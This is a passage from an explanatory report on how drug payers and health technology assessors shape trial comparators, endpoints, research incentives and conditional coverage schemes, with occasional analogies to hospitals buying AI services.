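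*Improving Interactions Between Health Technology Assessment Bodies and Regulatory Agencies* describes two trials that companies changed after assessors asked for different comparators. In the first, a company planned to compare its new treatment for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, with a licensed drug, and the EMA agreed. An assessor at the meeting wanted a comparator that doctors used routinely although it was not licensed for the purpose, so the company added another group of patients to include both. The second trial was for a rare cancer for which no drug was licensed. The company proposed standard care as the comparator, and the EMA again agreed, but the assessors asked for a drug that doctors were prescribing outside its licence, and the company adopted their suggestion.

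Such consultations have become common. Wang, McAuslane and colleagues (2022) surveyed nine large drug companies for *Building HTA insights into the drug development plan*. The companies had sought outside advice on assessors' requirements for 12% of products whose main trial began between 2004 and 2008, and for 71% of those whose main trial began between 2014 and 2018. Part of the increase is because few assessment bodies offered formal advice in the earlier years. The G-BA and NICE gave the most advice.

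The companies said the advice changed their plans after 46% of meetings with a single assessment body and 58% of joint meetings with a regulator. Meetings held before the main trial began led to a change 56% of the time, compared with 39% for later ones. When companies did not follow the advice, they usually said it was unfeasible or had come too late. The survey did not record what the changes were, so they may have ranged from a new questionnaire to an extra group of patients.

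In *The impact of parallel regulatory–health technology assessment scientific advice on clinical development*, Tafuri, Lucas and colleagues (2018) compared the advice that regulators and assessment bodies gave companies in 31 joint meetings with the trials the companies then ran. In 12 of 21 trials, the comparator satisfied both the regulators and at least one assessment body. In seven it satisfied only the regulators, and in two it satisfied neither. No company chose a comparator that only the assessors wanted. When the two sides disagreed and a company could not satisfy both, it usually followed the regulators' advice.

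Cost is one reason. Suppose a new drug helps 50% of patients, an existing drug helps 45% and a placebo helps 30%. Under the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 90 patients per group to show that the new drug beats the placebo, but nearly 1,600 per group to show that it beats the existing drug. The company would also be more likely to lose the larger trial.

*The Current Drug Development Paradigm* (2014), by Mestre-Ferrandiz, Deverka and colleagues, draws on interviews with 19 executives at five drug companies, which paid for the work. The executives gave similar reasons. They said that placebo trials need fewer patients and cost less, and that no single comparator suits every market because standard care varies between regions. One executive credited payers and assessors with Europe's move towards comparing new drugs with active treatments. Another, who worked on the American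 side, said that the company had until then concentrated on what regulators required.

Payers' demands may also remove some weak drugs before they reach a large trial, an effect that studies of completed trials would miss. In the interviews, six executives who dealt with European requirements discussed whether comparative evidence had affected decisions to continue or abandon a drug, and five said it had.

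### The dispute over endpoints

Companies and assessors also disagree about what a trial should measure. Staab, Isbary and colleagues (2016), most of whom worked for the drug company Roche, examined 65 German assessments in *Inconsistent approaches of the G-BA regarding acceptance of primary study endpoints*. The G-BA accepted the trial's main endpoint as relevant to patients in 31 cases, accepted part of it in nine and disregarded it in 25.

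For cancer drugs, the G-BA accepted survival as an endpoint every time. It rejected 15 of 19 endpoints that measured the disease itself, most often the time until the cancer grew or spread. It gave no weight to blood sugar in eight assessments of drugs for type 2 diabetes, but accepted it for type 1. For HIV and hepatitis C, it accepted the level of virus in the blood in all 13 assessments. Staab and colleagues call these decisions inconsistent because patients cannot directly feel either their blood sugar or viral load. Their count may overstate the rejections somewhat, because it includes cases where the G-BA did not mention the endpoint.

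The G-BA's decisions are easier to defend if the test is whether an endpoint predicts something that matters to patients. Clearing the hepatitis C virus generally means the patient is cured. Lower blood sugar is less conclusive. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis piece on added benefit of new drugs*, Stephen Evans, a drug safety researcher, gave the example of a drug that lowers blood sugar when no one has checked whether it also reduces heart disease or deaths. Checking that takes a larger and longer trial.

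But requiring evidence of longer survival can hide a real benefit. Justin Stebbing, a cancer specialist, pointed out on the same page that patients in the comparison group often receive the new drug later, which narrows the survival difference. The drug may still have shrunk tumours and eased symptoms. Gillies O'Bryan-Tear, who has helped companies apply for approval and for NHS funding, argued that this standard would have kept the lymphoma drug rituximab from patients, because its first study had no comparison group and measured only whether tumours responded. That warning applies less to Germany, where a poor assessment mainly lowers the price.

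Companies seem more willing to compromise on endpoints than on comparators. An extra measurement usually costs less than an extra group of patients. In all 23 trials where Tafuri and colleagues could check the main endpoint, it matched what the regulators and at least one assessment body wanted. In Wang and colleagues' survey, questions about how to measure patients' own reports of their health came up at 67% of advice meetings in 2013–2015 and 78% in 2016–2018.

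### Did the German law make any difference?

The Zurich study has no data from before 2011, but its earliest drugs provide a rough baseline. Large trials take years, so companies must have designed most of the trials behind the 2011–2012 approvals before the German law took effect. Of those approved uses, 78% had an appropriate comparison. The share then fell as companies had more time to adapt, so the law did not raise it overall. The baseline is less useful for judging the effect of payers in general, because Australia and England were already demanding evidence of value.

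The law may still have slowed a decline that had other causes. Drugs increasingly target small groups of patients, which makes large trials difficult. Standard care also changes while a trial is running. A company might begin a trial in 2018 against the best available treatment, and a better one might become standard in 2020. If the G-BA assesses the drug in 2022, it may call the comparator inappropriate. If standard care now changes faster than it used to, the share of appropriate comparators would fall without any change in companies' behaviour.

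A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these explanations. Researchers would need to compare the drugs with a similar group whose makers did not face the German demand. Giovanni Righetti could make such a comparison for prices, because each country has its own prices. He found that the law cut the negotiated prices of cancer drugs in Germany by 15.8%, with no similar change elsewhere, according to Nova SBE, a Portuguese business school. But a company typically uses the same large trials in Germany, France and the United States, so no major market has trials free of German influence.

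*Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* examined the 75 main trials behind the drugs that the FDA approved in 2020. Of these, 52% compared the drug with a placebo or similar control and only 17% with an active treatment. The lack of a national assessment body in the US does not fully explain this, because many of the same trials also supported applications in Europe, where payers had been asking for active comparators for years.

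The international market also helps to explain why a law that cut prices did not produce more comparative trials. Suppose a comparison with standard care would add €80 million to a drug's trial costs, and a good result would earn the company an extra €30 million in Germany. The company would not run the comparison for the German income alone. If three other countries accepted the same comparator and each paid €30 million more for a good result, the company could gain €120 million in total. The comparison would then be worthwhile if its chance of success were above two in three. If each country wanted a different comparator, the company would need more groups of patients and the trial would cost more. A single hospital that asks an AI developer for a comparison has the same problem, though testing software may cost far less than a drug trial.

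European governments have begun to pool their demands. *Challenges and ongoing initiatives towards better integrated EU scientific advice* explains that joint assessments of new drugs' benefits started in 2025, and that companies can now seek joint advice from the member states' assessment bodies, with or without parallel advice from the EMA. Each country still decides for itself what to pay. The EMA's *Early dialogue with regulators and HTA bodies* found that one trial or development programme could have met the needs of both regulators and assessors in about 70% of the 31 joint advice procedures it reviewed. It is too early to see the effect on trials, since most drugs now reaching assessors entered their main trials before the joint system began.

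### Whether the demands are practical

Drug companies argue that some of the evidence payers want is impossible to produce. Tomeczkowski and colleagues, most of whom work in the industry, note that the G-BA increasingly asks companies to compare a drug with whatever treatment a doctor would choose for each patient. The share of such cases has risen from 2% to 16%, and 68% of them end in a finding of no added benefit. The assessors accepted the evidence and found the effect too small in only 14%. They conclude that most of the poor grades reflect evidence that companies could not generate or that assessors would not accept, rather than drugs that do not work. But this conclusion groups trials that were impossible with trials that companies could have run differently.

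Even a direct comparison with a rival drug may not satisfy assessors. Pink Sheet's *Comparator Issues Thwart Cosentyx Benefit Assessment In Germany* reports that Novartis tested Cosentyx against an established rival, etanercept, but IQWiG ruled the comparison unfair because the trial had not ensured adequate care for all patients. A company that expects such a ruling has less reason to pay for a comparison. Citeline's *Industry Demands Rethink Of German HTA Data Requirements* reports that industry associations want more flexible rules and more use of evidence collected after a drug's launch.

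IQWiG replies that companies rarely carry out or publish studies after launch, and that the published ones rarely confirm an added benefit. It wants comparisons with standard treatment to be compulsory by the time a drug enters the market. Evans warned that larger trials before launch would delay new drugs and raise their prices, and said that this "may or may not be a price worth paying".

For small groups of patients, IQWiG proposes cheaper ways to keep the random assignment that makes a comparison fair. For instance, several new drugs can share one comparison group, or researchers can run a trial within an existing patient registry. Assessors and regulators discussed such designs in 2024 and agreed that both prefer randomised trials, according to IQWiG's *European HTA agencies and the EMA developed joint positions for better evidence* (2025). Wieseler also called for "effective incentives"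 for companies to produce comparative data, when Germany had already been linking prices to such data for 14 years.

The companies' objection is strongest for drugs aimed at a rare mutation, because a company may struggle to find enough patients. It is weak for type 2 diabetes, which has millions of patients and several established treatments. *Trial Design and Market Access Implications* (Khoury, Duque and Freiberg, 2015), written by consultants who advise drug companies, covers 49 assessments of diabetes drugs in Germany, France and England. The company had chosen an inappropriate comparator in ten of them, and eight of those ten ended in rejection.

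## How far payers' money steers drug research

Payers' demands have not made comparative trials more common in Europe overall, but payers may also influence which drugs companies try to develop. When payers spend more, companies have a reason to do more research. That spending may also change the kind of research they do, for example by favouring close relatives of drugs that already sell well over new approaches. A buyer who wants better products should care about both the amount and the kind of research, but economists have mostly measured the amount.

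### The elasticity of innovation

The elasticity of innovation is the percentage change in innovation that results from a 1% change in revenue. Researchers usually measure innovation by counting the new drugs that enter human trials or reach the market. If revenue falls by 10% and companies then start 5% fewer trials, the elasticity is 0.5.

Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025), in *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, reviewed the estimates for the Schaeffer Center at the University of Southern California, which funded the work. They begin with a simple model of a company deciding how much to spend on research. If it spends I, it has a probability p(I) of producing a drug that will earn a profit of π. The company discounts that later profit at a rate r, and φ(I) is what the spending costs it, including the cost of raising the money. It chooses I to maximise:

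p(I) × π ÷ (1 + r) − φ(I)

Each extra dollar a drug company spends on research raises the chance of success by less than the one before, so the company stops when the next dollar is likely to bring in less than a dollar. If a payer's policy raises the expected profit, the company has reason to spend more.

Every credible study in the review found a positive elasticity, but the estimates vary widely. Acemoglu and Linn predicted demand for different drugs from changes in the age and income of the US population, and reported an elasticity of 4 to 6. But a 1% rise in predicted demand went with a 4% rise in actual sales, so the elasticity with respect to actual sales is only 1 to 1.5. Dubois and colleagues found an elasticity of 0.23 for worldwide revenue. The US supplies about 40% of that revenue, so if companies responded only to US sales, the US elasticity would be about 0.58. A model that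 the Congressional Budget Office uses implies an elasticity of at least 0.45.

Filson and colleagues conclude that a lasting 10% fall in expected US revenue would typically reduce innovation by 2.5% to 15% in the long run, an elasticity of 0.25 to 1.5. This range is their judgement of the literature, not a statistical margin of error, and one of the models behind it is Filson's own. They also warn that no single figure fits every case. A small price cut leaves most projects profitable, but cutting prices to the cost of production would end private research.

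Filson's model suggests that the initial response is larger than the lasting one. If every country abandoned price controls, the number of research programmes would almost triple at first. Companies would then expect more competition from one another's new drugs and cut back, and the number would settle about 50% above where it started. In the same model, price controls harm innovation less when they let better drugs earn more. That supports paying according to added benefit, although the result comes from a simulation, not a real payer's experience.

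### Medicare Part D as a natural experiment

A scientific breakthrough can increase both research on a disease and sales of drugs for it, so comparing high-revenue and low-revenue diseases would not show how much revenue affects research. Economists need a change in revenue that is unrelated to science, and Medicare provided one. Medicare mainly covers older Americans and used to pay for few drugs outside hospitals and doctors' offices. In 2003 Congress created Part D, which subsidises ordinary prescriptions through private insurance plans, and coverage began in January 2006.

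Companies could expect both more sales and higher prices. About 29% of the people in Part D plans had previously received their drugs through Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, which was entitled to the lowest price any private payer got. The new law barred the federal government from negotiating Part D prices.

The change mattered far more for Alzheimer's drugs than for contraceptives. If revenue drives research, then after 2003 research on drugs that older people use should have outgrown its earlier trend by more than research on other drugs did. Blume-Kohout and Sood tested this in *The Impact of Medicare Part D on Pharmaceutical R&D* (2008) and again, with more years of data, in *Market size and innovation* (2013). For each class of drugs, they calculated the share of prescriptions that went to Medicare patients, which averaged about 42%. They then compared how the number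 of drugs entering trials changed after the law in classes with higher and lower shares. Their method accounted for events that affected all drugs in a given year, lasting differences between classes and each class's own trend.

The published version covers 49 classes from 1998 to 2010. In an average class, the number of drugs entering first human trials was about a quarter above trend in 2004–2005, a third above in 2006–2007 and half above in 2008–2010. That came to two or three additional drugs per class, according to an excerpt on the blog Healthcare Economist. The earlier version also looked at cancer and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Medicare already covered many drugs for these diseases, so Part D should have had less effect on research into them, and it did.

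The results imply an elasticity of about 2.8 for new drug launches, well above the long-run range. Filson and colleagues treat it as a short-run response that later competition would reduce. Some of the growth may also have displaced other research. In the 2008 version, the number of late-stage trials fell below trend in classes where Medicare patients filled at most 20% of prescriptions. A comparison between classes cannot show how much of the research was additional and how much companies had moved from other classes.

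### Most of the extra trials tested familiar approaches

Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla (2020), in *Expected Profits and The Scientific Novelty of Innovation*, used the same natural experiment to study the kind of research that Part D encouraged. For each drug, they recorded the part of the body's chemistry that it acts on and how it acts, such as by blocking a particular protein. They then counted the earlier drugs that had used the same approach and reached at least the same stage of testing:

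Novelty = 1 ÷ (1 + number of earlier drugs)

The first drug to use an approach scores 1, the second 0.5 and the tenth 0.1. The hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir scored 1 because no drug at its stage had used its approach before, even though other treatments for the disease existed.

They sorted trials into four groups by novelty and estimated how many more took place in each group from 2012 to 2018 because of Part D:

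| Novelty of the approach | Increase in trials |
|---|---|
| Least novel (about 65 earlier drugs on average) | 106% |
| Second group | 32% |
| Third group (two or three earlier drugs on average) | 11% |
| Most novel (no earlier drug) | 14% |

These counts include preclinical work in laboratories and animals, a cheaper stage at which the increase was more even across the four groups. Companies may have tried new approaches at that stage without taking many of them into human trials. The version published two years later, *Does consumer demand pull scientifically novel drug innovation?* (2022), also concludes that the response strongly favoured follow-on drugs.

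New approaches take longer to develop, and trials in the most novel group increased only from 2015. More may have begun after the data ended in 2018, although companies had almost 15 years to respond before then. Part D was also a modest change for an industry with about $400 billion in annual US revenue. It enrolled nearly 26 million older people in its first year, but only about 5 million of them had previously lacked drug coverage. Dranove and colleagues warn against applying their estimates to much larger changes or assuming that a cut in revenue would have the same effect in reverse.

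One possible explanation is that the best novel projects were already worth pursuing before Part D, so the extra money mainly made more follow-on drugs profitable. Another is that companies cannot develop a new approach until basic science has discovered it. *Market Size and Research* found that Part D had no causal effect on biomedical research in the decade after it began, which fits this explanation.

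Novelty is an imperfect measure of benefit to patients. The twentieth drug of a type may have fewer side effects than the first or force prices down, and the first may not work. The novelty scores do have some connection with value, since the 200 best-selling drugs of 2017 averaged 0.39 in late-stage trials, compared with 0.29 for other recent drugs. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Pharmaceutical Profits and the Social Value of Innovation* (2014), used a measure closer to benefit. It found no increase in biotechnology products with fast-track or priority-review status, which the FDA gives to drugs that may address an unmet need or improve on existing treatment. In a later review, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Impact of financial incentives on the value of the marginal drug* (2025), Garthwaite writes that the exact benefits of the additional research "remain unclear".

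Part D did not tie payment to added benefit. A company could earn the extra revenue with another version of an existing drug, which was usually less risky to develop than a new approach. How companies responded to this untargeted money therefore doesn't show how they would have responded if Medicare had paid more only for drugs that were demonstrably better than the alternatives.

### When payers refuse another similar drug

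American insurers have since run something closer to that experiment. Most hire pharmacy benefit managers, companies that run their drug plans and bargain with manufacturers. These managers used to cover every drug the FDA approved, though patients had to pay more towards some than others. In 2012 they began to exclude some expensive drugs when cheaper substitutes existed. Over the next five years, the three largest managers excluded 300 drugs between them. The blood pressure drug Edarbi, for example, won approval in 2011, but the two largest managers almost immediately refused to cover it because several similar drugs were available. By September 2013 its manufacturer, Takeda, had decided to sell the US rights.

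*Insurance Design and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Agha, Kim and Li, 2022) estimated each drug class's risk of exclusion from its characteristics before the policy began, such as the number of existing treatments and patients. After the policy began, development fell by 11%, relative to other classes, for each standard deviation of additional risk (roughly the typical difference between a class and the average). The threat of exclusion reduced development most in classes that already had many treatments and in those with less novel science, which is the sort of research Part D had encouraged.

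This is the best evidence here that payers can influence the kind of research companies do, but it has two limits. As Agha and colleagues point out, their method cannot show whether companies moved the money into more original drugs or did less research. The managers also acted mainly on whether a cheaper substitute existed, and used the threat of exclusion to get larger discounts. They did not promise to cover any drug whose maker could prove it was better, so the results do not show how companies would respond to such a promise.

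China's national insurer negotiates substantial price cuts for innovative drugs and in return covers them for more patients. *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) compared trials of new drugs with trials of vaccines, which the policy did not affect. It found that the policy led to 0.56 more drug trials per disease each year, with larger effects for more novel drugs. So a payer can cut prices without discouraging research if it brings the manufacturer enough new sales.

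### The dispute over US price negotiation

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 allowed Medicare to negotiate the prices of some drugs with more than $200 million in annual Medicare sales. Negotiated prices can take effect nine years after approval for small molecules, which include most pills, and 13 years after approval for biologics, which come from living organisms. The first ten negotiated prices took effect in 2026, and Medicare will add 15 drugs in 2027, according to ISPOR's *The Inflation Reduction Act and Medicare Drug Pricing*. But the law also caps Medicare patients' own spending on drugs at $2,000 a year, which may lead them to use more, so its overall effect on companies' revenue is uncertain.

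The National Pharmaceutical Council (NPC), a drug-industry body, argues that the law has reduced research. Its paper *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026), written by NPC employees without outside funding, reports that companies started an average of 144 trials of approved drugs a month before the law and 92 afterwards, a fall of 37%. For cancer drugs, trials of small molecules fell by 41% and trials of biologics by 36%. BioCentury's *IRA diverting early-stage investment from Medicare, small molecules* (2025) describes an earlier industry-funded analysis that also reported steep falls in early trials.

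The NPC acknowledges that its findings do not prove cause and effect. Government-funded trials, its comparison group, also fell, by 28%, though that decline did not clearly begin with the law. The choice of drugs may explain part of both declines, because the sample includes only drugs approved by March 2026. A drug that entered trials in 2016 had ten years to win approval and enter the sample, but one that entered trials in mid-2024 had less than two. The count would therefore fall in later years even if companies had changed nothing. This bias should matter less for the comparison between small molecules and biologics, because it affects both.

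Frank and Graham (2025), in *Research and development intensity and the Inflation Reduction Act’s prescription drug provisions*, found no evidence that the Act had reduced research. They work at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and received funding from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that has backed efforts to lower drug prices. They compared large drug companies that earned more of their 2019 revenue from Medicare with those that earned less. On average, the companies spent about 20% of revenue on research. After the law passed, that share rose by about one percentage point more at companies with high Medicare exposure than at those with low exposure, a difference that could be due to chance. The corresponding increase in the amount spent was statistically significant.

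The study leaves out small companies and ends in December 2024, before any negotiated price had taken effect. Every company in the sample was subject to the law, so the comparison would miss any effect that was the same for all of them.

Both sets of results could be correct, because the NPC counted trials of approved drugs while Frank and Graham measured total research spending. A company might stop testing an old drug for new uses and spend the money on new drugs, which will not face negotiation for years. Frank and Graham suggest the law may encourage this shift. If the NPC is right about small molecules, the law has also moved research towards biologics because their prices stay out of negotiation for longer, whether or not they are better for patients.

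### How much leverage one buyer has

The elasticity gives a rough estimate of how much a single buyer can affect research:

Change in innovation = elasticity × buyer's share of revenue × change in its payment

Suppose a group of hospitals provides 10% of a product's revenue and cuts its payment by 20%. The developer loses 2% of the product's revenue, which implies 0.5% to 3% less innovation. If the hospitals provided half of the revenue, the same cut would imply 2.5% to 15% less innovation. The effect on an AI developer would likewise depend on how much of its revenue came from the buyer.

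The drug figures are only a loose guide to AI. They describe lasting changes across whole drug markets, and the response may differ where few companies can compete. In Filson's model, if only a few companies have the necessary expertise and they earn unusually high profits, a small price cut may not reduce research at all. Few companies can train the most capable AI models, but they do not necessarily earn unusually high profits.

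The calculation also measures only the amount of research. The supply of evidence can respond much more strongly. If the product earns £100 million a year, the hospitals' 20% cut costs the developer £2 million a year. Suppose the hospitals offer to cancel the cut if a £500,000 study shows that the product works better than what they use now. Even counting only one year's revenue, the study is worth running if the developer thinks it has more than a one-in-four chance of success. The developer's total research might hardly change, but the hospitals would get their comparison. Without the offer, the same cut would give the developer no reason to run the study.

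## Paying first on condition that evidence follows

A buyer can pay less for a product until there is proof that it works, but many promising products reach the market before anyone could have finished the right study. Refusing to pay would deny patients something that may work, while paying in full would leave the company little reason to find out whether it does. Conditional coverage is a compromise in which the payer pays now, provided someone collects further evidence.

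### How conditional coverage works

The process has five steps:

1. The payer identifies a specific doubt, such as whether a heart device that worked in trials on 65-year-olds also helps people of 85.
2. The payer and the company agree on a study that could resolve the doubt, including which patients it will follow, what it will compare and how long it will last.
3. The payer pays in the meantime, either for every suitable patient or only for those in the study, and often at a discount.
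4. When the study ends, the payer reviews the result.
5. The payer then continues to pay, changes the price or stops.

The second step can rule out the arrangement. NICE declined temporary funding for donanemab because it did not expect the extra data to settle its doubts.

### When to pay early and when to wait

Further evidence is worth paying for only if it could change the payer's decision. Suppose a new treatment could go to 1,000 patients a year for ten years. The payer thinks there is a 60% chance that it brings a net benefit of £6,000 per patient and a 40% chance that it brings a net loss of £4,000. The average is a benefit of £2,000, so the payer would do better to fund the treatment than to reject it outright. A two-year study costing £3 million would reveal which figure is right, and if the answer is bad, the payer could spare the 8,000 patients of the remaining eight years:

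Value of the study = chance of a bad result × loss avoided per patient × patients still to be treated − cost of the study

That gives 0.4 × £4,000 × 8,000 − £3 million, or £9.8 million. But the payer must also decide what to do during the two-year study, and that depends on how hard it would be to stop paying later.

| Choice | Expected net benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pay for everyone, with no study | £20 million |
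| Wait for the study, then pay if the result is good | £25.8 million |
| Pay during the study, then stop if the result is bad | £29.8 million, minus 40% of the cost of stopping |

The cost of stopping includes moving patients to another treatment, retraining staff and fighting appeals. In this example, paying early is better than waiting if stopping would cost less than £10 million. If the company cut its price by £2,000 per patient during the study, that limit would rise to £20 million. If the payer were never willing to stop, the study would be wasted and paying early without the discount would yield only £17 million, the worst of the possible results.

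Early payment can also ruin the study. Patients who can get the new treatment anyway have little reason to join a trial in which half of them would receive the old one. A payer can avoid this by paying only for patients who take part.

### Medicare's conditions seldom end

US law allows Medicare to pay only for what is "reasonable and necessary" for its members, as *Funding of evidence included within public comments* explains. FDA approval is not enough to show that a product meets this standard, partly because the trials behind it often include few people as old or as ill as Medicare's patients. Since 2005, Medicare has therefore covered some products only for patients whose doctors supply data to an approved trial or registry. A registry records what happens to everyone who receives a treatment, usually without a randomly chosen comparison group.

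In *Research Derived From Medicare’s Coverage With Evidence Development Program*, Janda, Moneer and colleagues (2025) examined the 116 studies Medicare had approved under the program. The studies covered 26 products and services, including 19 devices but only two drugs. By July 2023, 32 studies were complete, 52 were still running, 14 had ended early, and the status of 16 was unknown. Only 53 of the 116 had led to a published article, and 11 of the 32 completed studies had led to none.

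The programme's studies produced 556 articles, 82% of them about heart treatments, and eight registries accounted for about half of the total. Clinical guidelines cite roughly a third of the articles, but Janda and colleagues could not tell whether researchers would have done the same work without Medicare's condition.

Zeitler, Gilstrap and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage With Evidence Development*, measured how often the evidence changed what Medicare paid for. They covered all 27 cases since 2005 in which Medicare had made payment conditional on further evidence. In four cases, Medicare decided after 4 to 12 years that the evidence was adequate and lifted the condition. It revoked its national policy on artificial hearts after 13 years and on home oxygen for cluster headaches after 10, leaving both decisions to its regional contractors. The other 21 conditions were still in place, though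 some were recent. None of the six closed cases ended with Medicare stopping payment nationwide because of a bad study result. The USC Schaeffer Center's *How Medicare’s Evidence Requirements Create Barriers to Equitable Healthcare Access* adds a later case, a brain scan for amyloid, which Medicare also left to the regional contractors.

The best-known success, Medicare's coverage of transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR), took 14 years. TAVR lets doctors replace a narrowed heart valve through a blood vessel instead of opening the chest. Medicare set its condition on TAVR in 2012. It opened a review in December 2025, as Cardiac Interventions Today's *CMS Initiates National Coverage Analysis on TAVR* (2025) reports. In September 2026 it lifted the condition for patients with symptoms and set a new one for patients without them, according to Zenopa's *CMS Extends TAVR Medicare Coverage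 in Win for Edwards* (2026). The review followed a request from Edwards Lifesciences, the leading manufacturer, which had just won FDA approval for use in patients without symptoms. Three American heart societies, ACC, SCAI and STS (2026), credit the old condition with establishing national registries and close checks on quality. The ACC (American College of Cardiology) is not neutral, because it runs several of the registries that Medicare's conditions rely on.

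Zeitler and colleagues blame the delays largely on how Medicare writes its conditions. It sets no date for reviewing the evidence and does not state in advance which result would count as success. A company may therefore hesitate to fund a study that could run indefinitely and might end the coverage it already has. In four early conditions, Medicare did not specify a question for studies to answer. Four had no approved study, which in practice left patients without coverage. For home oxygen, no company expected to earn enough to pay for a trial, and Medicare concluded after ten years that nobody would propose one.

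Hospitals can also have to keep collecting data after it stops being useful. For more than 12 years, Medicare required them to enter data in a registry on patients who received implanted defibrillators, devices that correct a dangerous heart rhythm. The registry never became part of hospitals' normal work, and many had a strong reason to leave it once Medicare dropped the requirement in 2018.

Conditions may also keep treatments from some patients. The USC Schaeffer Center found that rural patients made up 16.3% of discharges at hospitals in the required registries, against 25.4% at other hospitals. Large city hospitals would probably adopt new heart devices first anyway, so the comparison does not show that the conditions caused the gap. But it suggests that the registries cover an unrepresentative group of patients, which matters because Medicare set many of the conditions to learn about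 typical patients.

*Medicare Coverage Of Medical Technologies In A New Era* (Tunis, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025) argues for repairing the programme with faster, more flexible studies rather than abolishing it. US officials are also trying to reduce the need for the programme. Under a new scheme for breakthrough devices, Medicare will work with the FDA and manufacturers earlier, so that the evidence companies collect for approval can also support the decision to pay, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS, FDA announce new program to speed up Medicare coverage*.

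### The Dutch programme plans for the exit

The Netherlands has tried conditional coverage twice. Between 2006 and 2012, it paid for expensive hospital drugs for four years while researchers studied their use and cost-effectiveness. Of the 12 drugs that reached the four-year review, 11 needed an extension, and the research did not provide enough evidence for a decision. Versteeg, Stam and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage with evidence development for medicines with insufficient evidence of clinical benefit*, describe the programme that replaced the first scheme in 2019. Several of them work at the National Health Care Institute, which runs the new programme.

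The new programme accepts only drugs that address an unmet medical need and either treat a rare disease or were approved by the European regulator on limited evidence. A company must apply jointly with an independent research centre, the doctors' association and the patients' organisation. The institute accepts the drug only if the proposed study is likely to answer the question within seven years, or 14 in special cases. The health ministry then negotiates a price, and the company pays for the research. Insurers cover the drug only for patients who take part in the data collection. The independent researchers analyse the data, and the institute checks progress every year.

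Before the first payment, everyone involved also signs an agreement on how coverage would end. The Dutch included this because withdrawing a treatment is difficult even when the evidence against it is strong. An earlier Dutch evaluation found that withdrawals were more likely to succeed when doctors and patient groups supported them, when something could soften the effect on patients, and when the parties had no financial interest in continued payment.

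Officials expected two drugs a year. By April 2025, only six had entered or were preparing to enter:

| Drug | What happened |
|---|---|
| Larotrectinib and entrectinib (cancers with a particular mutation) | Left a special version of the programme after 22 months with regular coverage |
| Ataluren (Duchenne muscular dystrophy) | Lost its European licence |
| Parathyroid hormone (a hormone deficiency) | The company stopped making it |
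| Teduglutide (a bowel disorder) | In the programme |
| Atidarsagene autotemcel (an inherited brain disease) | Still negotiating the agreement and price |

The two cancer drugs skipped the normal research plan, and the institute judged them mainly on international data. No drug has yet gone through the regular programme to a final review, so nobody knows whether the evidence it produces will be good enough to base a decision on.

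Ataluren shows how slowly a payer can stop covering a drug, even when the regulator does most of the evaluation. The European regulator's expert committee first recommended against renewing the drug's licence in September 2023, because the studies it had required showed too little effect. The Dutch programme stopped admitting patients but kept treating those already on the drug while the committee considered new data. The committee rejected the drug three more times, and the European Commission ended the licence in March 2025. Dutch coverage stopped the next month, 19 months after the first negative opinion.

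The demanding terms may also explain the small number of drugs. The institute invited the makers of four suitable drugs to apply, and none did. One company said collecting data on Dutch patients was not worth the time and money, and it would rather wait for the studies the European regulator already required. The Netherlands is a small market and, like a single hospital, offers little revenue in return.

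### Aducanumab and the charge that Medicare overruled the FDA

In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's drug for early Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped both of its large trials early after an interim analysis predicted failure. A later analysis found that patients on a high dose declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other. The FDA therefore relied on a surrogate endpoint, the reduction of amyloid in the brain, and required Biogen to run another trial to confirm that patients benefited.

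Medicare would have been the main payer, since most people with the disease are over 65. In 2022 it limited coverage to patients in approved studies, as *Real-world evidence for coverage determination of treatments for rare diseases* describes. The limit applied to all amyloid antibodies, but Medicare set a less strict condition for any that won full approval on evidence of a benefit to patients. Sales of aducanumab remained very small. In 2024 Biogen abandoned the drug and ended the confirmatory trial, so Medicare and the FDA did not learn from it whether the drug benefits patients.

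Supporters of the decision argue that it protected patients. Like donanemab, aducanumab can cause brain swelling and bleeding, and Medicare's patients tend to be older and have more illnesses than trial participants. If the drug did nothing for memory, wide use would have exposed many of them to those risks for no benefit. Inside a study, doctors would at least monitor them closely, and their results would help later patients. Paying for everyone's treatment would also have given Biogen less reason to finish its trial quickly.

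Opponents argued that the FDA had already weighed benefits against risks and that a payer should not do so again. The Alliance for Aging Research (2022), an advocacy group, and its allies made this case against conditional coverage in general. They said it exceeded Medicare's authority and had often impeded data collection. They asked Medicare to cover every drug the FDA approves, with exceptions such as safety recalls, which would remove Medicare's review as a second gate after the FDA's.

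The legal part of this objection is weak, because Congress gave Medicare its own test. Medicare was also asking whether patients' memory and daily lives improved, which the FDA had left unanswered. The practical part is stronger. Conditional coverage gives patients access only if there is a study to join. Zeitler and colleagues listed the Alzheimer's antibodies among the four treatments with no study, although Medicare had only just set the condition when their review appeared. For a patient who lived far from a trial, conditional coverage was the same as a refusal. Medicare could have answered much of the criticism by having a large study ready when it announced the decision.

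### Terms that make a condition enforceable

These programmes suggest that a condition needs four terms. The first is a named study with a specific question, a comparator, a funder and a result that would count as success. The home oxygen programme had none of these. An independent analyst, as in the Netherlands, makes it harder for a company to present a poor result as a good one.

Conditional payment also needs a realistic deadline, with checks along the way. The first Dutch programme gave almost every drug the same four years, and almost every drug overran. The current programme sets a separate period for each drug.

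The deadline means little unless missing it costs the company money. Suppose a drug earns £20 million a year under conditional coverage and would earn £5 million if the payer treated it as no better than its comparator. A company that expects a bad result gains £15 million for every year it delays. If the price falls automatically to the lower level at the deadline, the company gains nothing by missing it, and the payer does not have to argue for the cut. Germany applies a similar rule from the start by treating a drug with missing evidence as having no added benefit. A fair contract would allow an extension if, for example, a rare disease had fewer patients than expected, but the company should have to justify it.

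Finally, the payer needs a workable way to stop paying for a drug. Before it starts paying, it should know what current patients would receive instead, who would tell them and how long the change would take. A price cut is often easier than a withdrawal, because patients keep the drug while the payer limits its loss. But a price cut does not help if the drug harms people or would be poor value even if it were free.

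### Applying the terms to an AI service

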